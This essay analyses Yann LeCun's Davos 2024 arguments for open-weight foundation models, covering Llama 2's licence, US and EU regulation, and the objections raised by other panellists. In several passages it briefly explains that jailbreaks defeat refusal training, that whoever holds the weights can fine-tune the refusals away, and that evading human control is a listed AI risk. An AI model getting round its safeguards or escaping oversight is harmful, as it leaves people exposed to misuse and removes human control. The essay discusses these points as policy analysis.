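# Yann LeCun's case for open-source foundation models at Davos, January 2024

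## The dispute over openly released AI models in 2023

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who in January 2024 was Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University. He argued that month at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, that the models behind AI assistants must be open source, because otherwise a few private companies would control people's access to information. Researchers, company heads and governments had disagreed throughout 2023, often bitterly, about whether developers should let the public download their most capable models or keep them on their own servers.

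LeCun's views carried weight because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep neural networks, the technique behind current AI systems. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning publicly that AI might end in catastrophe, but LeCun disagreed. He also worked for Meta, which had a stake in the outcome. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that he had joined the company, then called Facebook, in 2013 to build its research laboratory, FAIR, and that he advised it on AI strategy but did not develop products or policies.

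### Llama 2 and the meaning of "open"

The dispute concerns foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and others then adapt to many uses. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone with the file of finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to suit a particular language, task or set of values. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training cost.

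With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, the weights stay on the owner's machines and users send their requests to a service. The owner can log or refuse requests, ban abusive users, or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has none of these powers over the downloaded copies.

Meta's Llama 2, released on 18 July 2023, was the best-known open-weight model of that year. Meta's policy of open release began in February with Llama 2's predecessor, LLaMA. According to Nover's *Why Meta opened up*, LeCun proposed releasing LLaMA openly when ChatGPT was drawing most of the attention and Meta felt left behind. The company's lawyers warned of possible trouble with regulators, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, sided with LeCun. LeCun wrote in an autumn 2023 post that interest in LLaMA convinced Meta's leadership to release Llama 2.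 The post is preserved in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

Meta called Llama 2 open source. Its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets most people use, copy and modify the model free of charge, but with restrictions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released must request a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Nobody may use the model or its output to improve a competing large language model. An attached policy prohibits many uses, including military work, regulated drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure. Fortune (2023) noted that the user threshold seemed to exclude a few of Meta's social media rivals, such as Snapchat, which had 750 million users.

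The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source, and its *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* accuses Meta of confusing the term with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Under the definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour, and Llama 2's licence does both. The organisation insisted on these rules because nobody can tell in advance how software will prove useful. The Linux operating system reached medical devices and rockets because no licence prevented it, and a ban on use in critical infrastructure might block valuable work along with the dangerous kind.

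A second objection would remain even if the licence were better. Ho and Liang (2024), both of Stanford University, pointed out that the openness of a foundation model depends on weights, documentation, training data and computing power as well as source code. Meta's licence lists weights and code among the materials it covers, but not training data. An outsider could therefore run and alter Llama 2 but could not rebuild it or check what it had been trained on. The accurate term for such a model is "open-weight", though LeCun and Meta continued to say "open source".

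### Two fears

People who opposed releasing weights worried first that it was irreversible. A developer can quickly fix or withdraw a service but cannot recall a file that strangers have copied. Meta had offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within weeks the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks. Fine-tuning makes this worse, because a model learns to refuse dangerous requests through changes to its weights, and anyone who has the weights can train those refusals away. Licence terms are little help. David Evan Harris, a former Meta research manager whom Nover interviewed, said of Llama's restrictions that "the threat of lawsuit is the enforcement". That threat might worry Google or TikTok but is unlikely to deter a fraudster or a foreign intelligence service.

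In the summer of 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that it had effectively "put a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors". The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, later consulted the public on open models and collected further concerns, including that attackers could use them to develop attacks on closed models built from similar data, and that nobody monitors open models for uses such as fake intimate images or mass disinformation. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had already concluded that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". Hogg (2023) contrasted his remark with Meta's position in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*.

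The opposite fear was that government safety rules would drive out smaller developers. Testing, reporting and licensing cost money, and a large company can absorb the expense more easily than a start-up or a group of volunteers. Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned in the Press Herald of "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". The worry had some support in the same report, which noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Congress he supported having an independent government body license AI. According to the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted regulation for established companies working on powerful models but cautioned governments against damaging competition. This differed somewhat from the position his critics attributed to him.

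In his Senate testimony, LeCun said that open models let outsiders find and repair flaws, spare small firms the cost of building their own, and give an industry a shared standard to build on, much as the internet did in 1992. He noted that the internet's infrastructure runs on open-source software. He also acknowledged that this "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced." Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which LeCun and more than 1,800 others signed that autumn, acknowledges that malicious people can abuse open models, but says that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny has tended to make technology safer.

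Much of the dispute depends on how much more a malicious person could do with an open model than with a search engine. In a post that survives in another Hugging Face dataset, LeCun called this "pretty much the most important question" about the short-term risks of language models, and added that there was no clear evidence so far of extra harm. He allowed that a model might save someone a bit of searching on biological weapons, but doubted that it would help with the laboratory work. These points were reasonable for the models of 2023, but they are weaker as a general defence of release, since the answer can change with every new generation of models while the old weights stay in circulation.

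### LeCun's posts of October and November 2023

In a long post on X on 29 October 2023, LeCun made his clearest statement that corporate control was the danger to worry about. He was replying to Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk. Tegmark had written earlier in the exchange that the arguments of Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone".

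LeCun answered the charge of lobbying by directing it at Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He wrote that they were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". DailyAI reproduces the opening of the post, with its date. Regulatory capture means that an industry's leading firms bend the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. LeCun said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were supplying the ammunition. Two days after the post, Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) quoted his warning that the campaign's success would be a "catastrophe" in which "a small number of companies will control AI".

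In the post, LeCun predicted that AI systems would become the repository of all human knowledge and culture. Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, quotes him as saying that "we *need* the platforms to be open source" so that everyone can contribute to them. Otherwise, he warned, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet", with consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote.

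The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* summarises LeCun's view of corporate control as "the most dangerous scenario imaginable". Later accounts have tended to repeat the superlative, but it is the outlet's paraphrase. LeCun himself wrote "catastrophe", along with a line about lying awake, and dismissed the doomsday scenarios as "preposterous". Since he gave those scenarios almost no credence, he did in effect rank corporate control as the worst outcome, but "worst" should not appear in quotation marks. The same article lists Sutskever among the three people LeCun accused of lobbying, whereas LeCun's post names Amodei.

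Hinton replied on 31 October, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," mocking the idea that the good side would always have bigger weapons. LeCun had already rejected the comparison in an earlier post, preserved in the Hugging Face collection, arguing that nuclear weapons are meant to wipe out cities while AI is meant to amplify human intelligence. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and was not seeking regulatory capture.

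Hinton also offered himself as evidence, having left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. He was replying to Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who had accused large companies of stoking fears of extinction to hold back open-source competitors. The remark is a good reply to Ng but a weaker one to LeCun, who had not accused the academics of bad faith. In a post of 31 October, LeCun said they were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI research under lock and key, and elsewhere he granted that Hassabis, at least, was sincere. His argument depends only on the effect of the rules, not on the motives of those who ask for them. By the same standard, Meta's motives do not determine whether he was right, although the company plainly had some. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want Llama to become for AI applications what Android is for phones.

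On 1 November, LeCun wrote that regulating products was fine, and necessary for something like driving assistance, but he opposed regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". In his posts that autumn he also predicted that "open source AI models will soon become unbeatable", arguing that a closed laboratory cannot stay ahead for long because people change jobs and ideas spread.

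### The executive order, the letter to Biden and the EU talks

The remark about computation levels was directed at a recent policy, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

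Companies developing such models had to tell the government how they were protecting the weights and how the models had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

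The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, or word fragments. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the order's general reporting threshold. The reporting rule did not cover Llama 2, the model at the centre of the dispute.

The order also did not forbid anyone to publish weights. Its section on "widely available" weights says that they can bring substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, "such as the removal of safeguards within the model". It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report its recommendations. In late 2023, advocates of openness had to fear what those recommendations might be and how far officials might extend the definition.

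The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organised a letter to President Biden within days of his executive order on AI. McNamara (2023) discussed the letter in *Open Source AI* on 3 November, and his main complaint was the order's "broad definitions". The Press Herald named Arthur Mensch of the French start-up Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify among the signatories. LeCun announced on X that he had signed too. His summary of the letter, which survives in the Hugging Face dataset, was that government rules on AI should encourage open platforms and must not get in their way. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

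The same dispute nearly stopped the European Union from passing the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 mainly as rules for products and uses, but in 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add duties for foundation models. Talks stalled in November after France and Germany objected. LeCun backed Mistral's position, which he summarized as regulating products rather than technology, promoting open foundation models and, at the very least, not favouring incumbents.

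On 9 December 2023, negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the EU's AI Act that gave open models a partial exemption. Under the law as later published, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation. Providers are exempt from this duty if they publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use under a free and open-source licence, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Whether a licence like Llama 2's counts as open source, already disputed, had therefore become a legal question too. Parliament and the member states had not yet adopted the text when LeCun arrived in Davos about five weeks after the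 agreement.

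## What LeCun argued in Davos in January 2024

LeCun took part in at least six public conversations in Davos that week. The two produced by the Forum are the best sources for his case because both have transcripts. On 16 January he joined the Forum's panel "The Expanding Universe of Generative Models", which ran from 15:00 to 15:45 according to Digital Watch's *The Expanding Universe of Generative Models* (2024). Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, moderated. The other speakers were Andrew Ng, Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, Daphne Koller of the biotechnology company Insitro, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. Colm Quin also interviewed LeCun for the Forum's podcast, Radio Davos.

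The World Economic Forum used speech-recognition software to transcribe both the panel and the interview, and warns readers to check the transcripts against the audio. Thompson published a fuller transcript of the panel in *WEF Panel*, which includes a concession that the Forum's version lacks.

Other organisations hosted the remaining conversations as side events. The agenda of AI House Davos, a venue on the town's promenade, lists LeCun twice on 16 January, before the Forum panel. He joined "AI Safety Unplugged" with Max Tegmark and others at 11:15, and spoke at a lunch on open source at 12:30. According to Cyber Valley's *AI House Davos*, the question for the lunch was how to use open-source development for innovation "without enabling harm". Imagination in Action, an events organisation, dates its own Davos meeting to 17 January. Tegmark moderated a panel there with LeCun, Stuart Russell,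 Daniela Rus of MIT and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. HackerNoon's *Deep Learning is Rubbish* describes another panel, hosted by the Financial Times, where LeCun and the neuroscientist Karl Friston discussed how to design AI. The public record of the side events is mostly video and short write-ups.

### The history argument

Thompson raised open source late in the Forum panel and asked LeCun to start. LeCun said that any technology people view as a "basic, common platform" eventually "ends up being open source". He gave the internet's software infrastructure as an example, and said this happens because open software is safer and progresses faster. On Radio Davos he predicted that AI platforms would also become open source, because openness is the most efficient way to spread them around the world.

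If common platforms tend to become open, and foundation models are becoming a common platform, then open models should win in the long run and companies that rely on closed ones are making a poor bet. This doesn't establish what governments should do. If the tendency were very strong, LeCun's campaign would even be unnecessary. His case requires a tendency strong enough to rely on but weak enough for legislation to stop. That position is coherent, but history supports it less than his confident phrasing suggests.

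One example is also weak evidence for a law of technology. Microsoft Windows was the common platform of personal computing for decades and stayed closed, and Ng immediately objected that computer chips have stayed closed too. Foundation models are also built differently from operating systems. Thousands of programmers can write an operating system a few lines at a time, contributing mostly their own labour, while a foundation model requires a training run that one organisation has to pay for in advance. Volunteers can fine-tune the resulting model, but they cannot build the original together.

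LeCun did not explain on the panel why open software should be safer. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did so in the company's statement from Davos, *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* (Clegg, 2024). He argued that thousands of outside developers and researchers find weaknesses that in-house teams would take much longer to solve. This fairly describes how open code improves, but outsiders mostly have to test a model's behaviour because they cannot read billions of weights as they would read a program. A fix also reaches only the people who download the new version.

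### The speed argument

LeCun next claimed that AI had advanced so fast over the previous decade because researchers practised open research. They posted results publicly as soon as they had them and released their code for everyone to reuse. He named PyTorch, the software framework most researchers use to build neural networks, as a shared tool that speeds up the whole field. He said progress would slow if legislators regulated open source "out of existence because of fears".

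Later in the panel, after Thompson mentioned a remark by Sam Altman, LeCun applied the point to OpenAI. He said OpenAI "does not have a monopoly on good ideas" and that it used PyTorch and transformers, the network design behind current language models, which researchers at other companies had published. He said OpenAI had profited from open research and had recently stopped contributing to it for competitive reasons.

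The claim about the past is persuasive, but the examples are papers and software tools, and the dispute was about weights. A company can publish its methods and keep its weights private, or release its weights without the training data, as Meta did with Llama 2. Evidence that shared code speeds up research therefore only indirectly supports releasing the most capable models. Clegg's statement has a better example. Researchers at Yale and the Swiss university EPFL used Llama 2 to build Meditron, a model to help guide clinical decisions, which they could not have done without the weights.

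The OpenAI example does not clearly favour LeCun either. OpenAI drew on shared research and then became closed, yet in January 2024 it had the best-known model in the world. This may be a good reason to worry about who will keep contributing to shared research, but it is not evidence that closed laboratories fall behind. LeCun's argument also assumes that faster progress is desirable, which Hinton, Bengio and others who feared advanced AI were questioning.

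### The diversity argument

Thompson then asked whether LeCun would still favour openness when some far more powerful Llama let people build artificial companions so absorbing that they stopped relating to each other. Was there no point at which he would stop? LeCun did not name one. He answered that the big question was what counts as acceptable behaviour for an AI system, and that people with different languages, cultures and values would disagree about it. From there he built the main argument of the week. With a premise about cost that he stated only in the interview, it runs as follows:

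1. AI assistants, in smart glasses, phones or other devices, will come to mediate all of people's dealings with the digital world.
2. People who differ in language, culture, values and interests need assistants that differ accordingly.
3. A handful of companies on the American West Coast cannot provide that variety.
4. Foundation models are too expensive for every group to train its own.
5. The groups therefore need shared base models that they can fine-tune, and these have to be open source.

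LeCun's first premise is a forecast, and his other premises matter much more if it is true. "All of our digital diet will be mediated by AI systems," he told the panel. On Radio Davos he described an assistant that is always with you, knows you, and might one day be as intelligent as a human assistant. He compared it to the one in Spike Jonze's film *Her* and added that it was "not for tomorrow". A company that ran the only assistant through which people read, searched and wrote would have much more influence over them than a company that ran one search engine among many sources of information.

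LeCun did not defend his claim about West Coast companies, and taken literally it is doubtful, because a closed model can work in many languages and adopt many points of view if its owner wants it to. The argument is stronger when it is about control. Even a company that could serve everybody would decide which views its assistant may express, and it could change those decisions later. LeCun's comparison with newspapers fits this version well. He said that people need a diverse population of AI systems for the same reason that they need a diverse press, and the usual objection to a press monopoly is that a single owner should not choose which opinions are printed, even if one newspaper could print several.

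The comparison with newspapers fits LeCun's remedy less well. Independent newspapers write their own copy, whereas assistants that different groups fine-tune from one base model share its training data, including any gaps and slants in it. The groups would also depend on the company that pays for the base model. If Meta decided not to publish the next Llama, they could keep using the old one, unlike customers of a closed service, but they could not make a successor.

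LeCun's argument for openness rests on the cost of training. If every country or community could afford to train a foundation model, AI could be diverse without anyone sharing weights. But LeCun said on Radio Davos that the platforms are "so expensive to train" that AI can be diverse only if they are open source. He added that many countries were embracing open platforms to preserve their culture and gain "some level of AI sovereignty". A government that builds public services on downloaded weights does not have to worry that a foreign supplier will switch them off.

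Even so, his premises support a weaker conclusion than his claim on the panel that "the basic foundation models will have to be open source". Variety requires several good base models that anyone can adapt, but other base models can be closed. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 closed without reducing cultural diversity, provided that the open alternatives were good enough for people to want assistants built on them. If the open models fell far behind, most people would probably choose the better assistant over the one that shared their values, and the open models would do little for diversity. Somebody also has to pay for fine-tuning the models and running the resulting assistants.

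Governments could also promote variety by jointly funding a public model, and closed providers could do so by letting customers fine-tune models through their services. The second option would leave the provider in charge, so it would not answer LeCun's objection to having people's information "under the control of a small number of private companies". A public model might answer it, but he discussed neither option in the panel or the interview.

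### The misuse reply

Thompson had described the fear in Washington that "bad guys" would modify open models and do harm with them. LeCun replied that if governments suppressed open source, malicious users would "get access to it anyway" and catch up with everyone else. In a longer answer to Quin, he said that the way to protect against such people is to keep moving so that they never get ahead. He argued that if defenders stay ahead, their countermeasures are better than the attacks, but that regulating research and development slows them down. He cited Meta's use of AI against disinformation, hate speech, child exploitation and terrorist propaganda.

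The claim that attackers will get access anyway is hard to reconcile with the premise that foundation models are too expensive for most countries to train. If most countries cannot afford to train one, criminals cannot either. They would have to wait for a release, steal the weights, or find a state willing to help. LeCun was plainly right that new restrictions would not take an already public model like Llama 2 out of anyone's hands. But withholding the weights of a more capable, unreleased model might keep them from many people for some time.

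The claim that defenders will stay ahead has a different problem, which is that openness gives both sides the same model. The defenders' lead has to come from something else, such as more computing power, private data or control of a platform. Meta had all of these when it filtered posts on Facebook, where it could see and delete every post. Defenders seldom have that much control elsewhere. A hospital may install a security update weeks after attackers have learned about the flaw, and a better classifier would do little against a biological weapon. LeCun did not go through such harms in either session. Later that month he gave TIME a blunter version of the reply, "my good AI against your bad AI", which Perrigo records in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*.

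LeCun conceded that defences against fake video were not yet ahead of the fakes. With elections due in the United States, India and Indonesia, he said that people could only partly detect fake videos, and that the industry had discussed watermarks but had not found a technical solution. Marking authentic footage instead would require camera and editing software makers to cooperate, which would take a while. He expected the public to become warier, as it had with email scams, but did not know how long that would take or how many people would be fooled in the meantime.

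LeCun also told Quin that a consensus had emerged over the previous six months, and that "everybody agrees" open source is good and should not be regulated out of existence. Clegg likewise reported a "clear shift in favor of openness" among delegates, and Ng (2024), in *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum*, found the conversation "much more sensible" than half a year earlier. All three men were campaigning for open models, however. The mood had changed, but "everybody" was an exaggeration, since Ng's letter also warns that large companies were still pressing for burdensome rules on open models.

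### What he conceded and what he did not claim

LeCun's position in Davos was more moderate than his slogan. Right after telling Quin that the platform for AI would need to be open source, he said, "Of course there is space for proprietary systems as well." On the panel, Koller said that not every model has to be open source and that she did not think LeCun was claiming otherwise. "No, I agree, I agree," he answered, according to Thompson. The exchange is missing from the Forum's transcript, so anyone who reads only that version could easily take him for an absolutist. Clegg also accepted that some proprietary models should stay closed, and he acknowledged that Meta thought openness was in its own interests.

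These concessions bring his conclusion closer to what the diversity argument can support, which is a strong shared base of open models with closed ones alongside. But he did not say which models might properly stay closed, or whether danger, as opposed to commercial advantage, could ever be a reason to keep one closed.

LeCun made another concession at the end of the panel, when Thompson asked what would have to happen for AI to make the world more equal. He said open-source dissemination was "a big factor for equality", but that economic equality was a matter for fiscal policy, not technology.

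LeCun warned in both the panel and the interview against letting a few companies control people's information, but he did not rank this above the other dangers of AI in either. He came closest to a ranking in the interview, where he called fake content "probably the short-term biggest question". The word "catastrophe" comes from the October 2023 posts that Tech Newsday reported. His remarks in *AI Safety Unplugged*, a write-up by Lakera, a fellow panellist's company, do not contain the ranking either. Attributing it to Davos would require finding it in the recordings of the side events.

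### The four-year-old and the language model

Well before open source came up on the panel, LeCun had argued that the language models of the day were missing something basic, and he supported this with a calculation that he repeated on Radio Davos. Developers train the largest models on about 10 trillion tokens of public text, at about 2 bytes per token:

10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

He said a person would need between 150,000 and 200,000 years to read this much. That is about right for someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day. He then estimated what a child sees by the age of four. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 11 hours a day, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes per second:

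16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun rounded this to 10¹⁵ and concluded that the child had taken in 50 times more data than the largest language model. (The interview transcript has "50 times" and then "15 times" in the next sentence. The arithmetic supports 50.) He told Thompson that the same 16,000 hours amount to about 30 minutes of YouTube uploads. So there was plenty of video to learn from, but nobody knew how to make machines learn from it as children do.

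His wording in this passage also needs checking, because the sources disagree. The Forum's transcript quotes LeCun as saying that the current approach to language models is "saturating", and Digital Watch also reports that he described saturation. Thompson gives the word as "accelerating", and a report in Communications Today quotes him as saying there was "no question of saturating". He almost certainly said "saturating", because he next said that developers were running out of data. Both panel transcripts also quote him as saying that "we can do this with LLMs today", where the context requires "can't".

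The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are rough. LeCun later revised them, and the gap almost disappeared. A slide quoted by PPC Land gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the text. The text figure had risen four- to fivefold, while the child's had fallen to about a tenth, which implies an optic nerve carrying 2 megabytes per second instead of 20. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says only that the child has seen "as much data" as the biggest model. Bytes are also a poor measure of learning, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next and text is much denser. The comparison makes it plausible that children learn a great deal without reading, but it cannot show what a model is unable to learn from text.

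LeCun proposed instead a system that learns a "world model", which it would use to predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. He wanted it to make abstract predictions rather than predict every pixel. When Thompson drops a pen, for example, nobody can foresee its exact path, but anyone can foresee that it will fall. The system could then plan a sequence of actions towards a goal while respecting safety guardrails. LeCun called this objective-driven AI and admitted that he could not show an example, "because it doesn't work yet". He said the necessary breakthroughs might take one year or ten, and that once they came, "nobody in their right mind" would use the current kind of language model.

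He did not connect this to open source in either session, but it helps to explain why the risks of release worried him so little. If current models cannot understand the physical world, remember, reason or plan, as he told Quin, then a malicious person gains only a little from downloading one, and the model cannot pursue dangerous aims of its own. If the powerful systems of the future will also have a different design, publishing today's weights does not reveal that design. Later that month, he told TIME that current models lacked much the same abilities.

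The inference is stronger for some risks than for others. A system that cannot plan is unlikely to escape human control, but a fraudster who wants ten thousand convincing emails does not need it to plan. The inference also applies only to the models of early 2024, whereas the diversity argument is about later ones. LeCun expected the assistants that would mediate everyone's digital life to be able to reason and plan, and he told Quin that they would eventually be smarter than people, with consequences that were "really hard to predict". He wanted the platforms for those systems to be open source too. The weaknesses of Llama 2 do not show whether that would be safe, and his assurance that guardrails would keep such systems under control does not account for people who have the weights and remove the guardrails.

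## How other speakers and the press responded

Thompson predicted when he opened the subject that the speakers on the Forum panel would "lean somewhat towards open source", and they did. None of them asked governments to restrict the release of models, but the others objected to parts of LeCun's case, mostly on commercial grounds.

### Objections on the Forum panel

Gomez answered first. He wanted a "hybrid" of open and closed models and did not think anyone had to choose between them. He said some kinds of model should be open so that independent developers can experiment with them, and even try to subvert the large West Coast companies, but businesses that want a competitive advantage should have the right to keep their models closed. (Cohere is such a business.) Gomez agreed that governments should not forbid open source, but said he did not know many people who were proposing it. This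 was awkward for LeCun, who had just warned against legislating open source "out of existence".

Thompson supported LeCun. He said that few people wanted a direct ban, but that submitting red-team results to the government under President Biden's executive order required "massive legal teams", and an open-source company could hardly comply. Gomez agreed, as did a second panellist (Ng according to the World Economic Forum, Lee according to Thompson).

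The text of the order only partly supports Thompson's remark. Companies did have to report red-team results, but the general threshold was far above the computing used to train Llama 2. A start-up fine-tuning Llama 2 had nothing to report, and a company that could pay for a training run above the threshold could also pay for lawyers. The remark is stronger as a concern about the future, because officials could change the criteria, and more developers would cross even a fixed threshold as computing became cheaper.

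Ng disputed LeCun's argument from history. He said he wished infrastructure naturally became open, but everyone in AI builds on clouds and on chips whose designs are closed. He concluded that people have to decide together how open a society they want and press governments for it. He said that in Washington he could "almost feel" the lobbying money behind rules that would shut out open source, and he thought overregulation was a much greater risk than underregulation. Ng's argument is a better basis for a political campaign than LeCun's prediction that common platforms end up open anyway.

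Lee described himself as "not maximally" in favour of open source, and doubted that the foundation model has to be fully open. He worried more that professors, students and hobbyists, any of whom might be the next inventor, would have little to learn from if one or two companies owned every good model. Koller argued that a company builds its model with particular uses in mind, so the model may be a poor starting point for somebody with a new idea or a new type of data. This happens easily in biology, where she worked. Her argument is easier to defend than LeCun's claim that a few West Coast companies cannot serve other cultures, because a company can hire people who speak Hindi but cannot foresee every use of its model.

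In his last answer on the panel, Lee said that AI was the first technological platform to come with "its own ideology, values and biases", and that different countries and religions should therefore develop their own models. This went further than LeCun, who expected them to fine-tune shared ones. Lee's company, 01.AI, had done something in between. Thompson had joked earlier about Washington's fear of a Chinese model that drew on American infrastructure "built by a French guy" and then rose quickly in the rankings on Hugging Face. He plainly meant 01.AI and LeCun, and Lee later said that his company had followed in Meta's footsteps. 01.AI's model was a good example both of the spread that LeCun wanted and of what worried American officials, but nobody on the panel pursued the point.

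Gomez, Lee and Koller all gave competitive advantage as the reason for keeping a model closed, and none of them mentioned danger. The panel therefore examined the economics of LeCun's position much more than its safety. Gomez did discuss misuse on Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, saying he was very concerned about bots that pass for people and make a political idea look more popular than it is. He wanted social media platforms to verify that their users are human, which would help against bots whether they run on open or closed models.

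### Altman's free machine

Thompson based his other challenge on remarks he had heard Sam Altman make at a dinner the night before. As Thompson retold it, Altman thought the best outcome would be for OpenAI to build a machine that exceeds artificial general intelligence (AGI) and give it away free to reduce income inequality. Thompson told Lee that, in that case, equality does not require open source.

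In Thompson's transcript, Lee answered that this was the kind of altruism "everyone will naturally doubt". The Forum's software mistranscribed "doubt" as "be about". LeCun then interrupted to say that OpenAI had no monopoly on good ideas and would not reach AGI by itself.

That reply disputes whether Altman would ever have such a machine to give away, but does not answer Thompson's point about what would follow if he did. A better reply, from the diversity argument, is that even a free service has an owner, who may one day start charging for it. Lee's suspicion also applies to Meta, which was giving away an expensive product for its own reasons, but Meta cannot take Llama 2 back from people who have downloaded it.

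### Tegmark, Suleyman and models that anyone can jailbreak

At the side events, LeCun met critics who worried about safety. At AI House, Tegmark said, "It's not a binary debate where you open source everything or nothing," according to Lakera (2024). Tegmark presumably wanted to sort models by how dangerous they are, whereas Gomez used almost the same words on the Forum panel to defend a company's commercial freedom. LeCun could have accepted Tegmark's statement, since he agreed with Koller the same day that some models may stay closed. LeCun and Tegmark would have had to discuss particular models to find out where they differed.

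At AI House, LeCun said that autoregressive language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next token, are "intrinsically unsafe". He said no amount of fine-tuning could fix them because "you can always jailbreak them." Jailbreaking a model means wording a request so that the model answers it despite its training to refuse.

If he was right, the owner of a closed model cannot promise that the model will keep refusing, and companies that present refusal training as their main protection have a weaker case. But the owner still controls the service and can screen out suspicious requests or retrain the model when a jailbreak becomes known. Someone who has the weights avoids these controls and does not need a jailbreak, since fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

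The remark therefore does more to weaken the case for release. Clegg wrote that Meta fine-tunes its models to fit its safety guidelines, but in LeCun's view this would not stop a determined user. Anyone who defends releasing a model must then be willing to defend releasing it without safeguards. LeCun was willing to do so for the models of early 2024, but he would need a new argument for a model that gave users much more than a search engine does.

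His panel the next day with Stuart Russell, Connor Leahy and Daniela Rus was probably a harder test. Imagination in Action, which offers a video of the panel, describes its subject as AI's future, ethics and safeguards, without mentioning open release or quoting any of the speakers.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, gave the bluntest warning about AI becoming widely available. In a World Economic Forum session called "Hard Power of AI", which the Forum excerpted on the podcast that carried LeCun's interview, he said that AI would eventually be available to everybody, "potentially in open source and in other forms", and that this would be "massively destabilising". He expected it to give everyone, including people with bad intentions, a cheap way to take actions in the world.

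Like LeCun, Suleyman argued from history. He said that useful general-purpose technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and then spread. He told his audience to assume that this would continue for decades and to manage the consequences. If he was right, keeping weights private would only delay the spread, though the delay could help anyone preparing a defence.

The two men differed more sharply over what the technology would soon be able to do. Suleyman was "pretty sure" that within five years an AI system could act as an entrepreneur, inventing a product, having it made and selling it at a profit, and that this ability would be cheap and perhaps open source. LeCun thought that current language models could not plan and that nobody yet knew how to build a system that could, a view that makes open release less worrying.

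### Had opinion in Davos moved?

LeCun, Clegg and Ng each came away from Davos saying that opinion had moved in their direction. They claimed that people had become friendlier to openness and had stopped talking about extinction.

The first claim has some support from people with no stake in Meta's strategy. Gomez sold closed models and still said that anyone who wanted to forbid open source was wrong. Tegmark, one of LeCun's main opponents, did not ask for a ban either, at least in Lakera's account. But the consensus LeCun described was that open source "should not be regulated out of existence", and by Gomez's account few people had wanted such regulation in the first place. People still disagreed about testing, reporting and licensing, and about which models were too dangerous to release, as Ng's letter, *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum*, shows. Ng complained that large companies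 were asking "don't we want to know if your open-source LLMs are safe?" to promote onerous requirements, though many supporters of open models would have thought the question fair.

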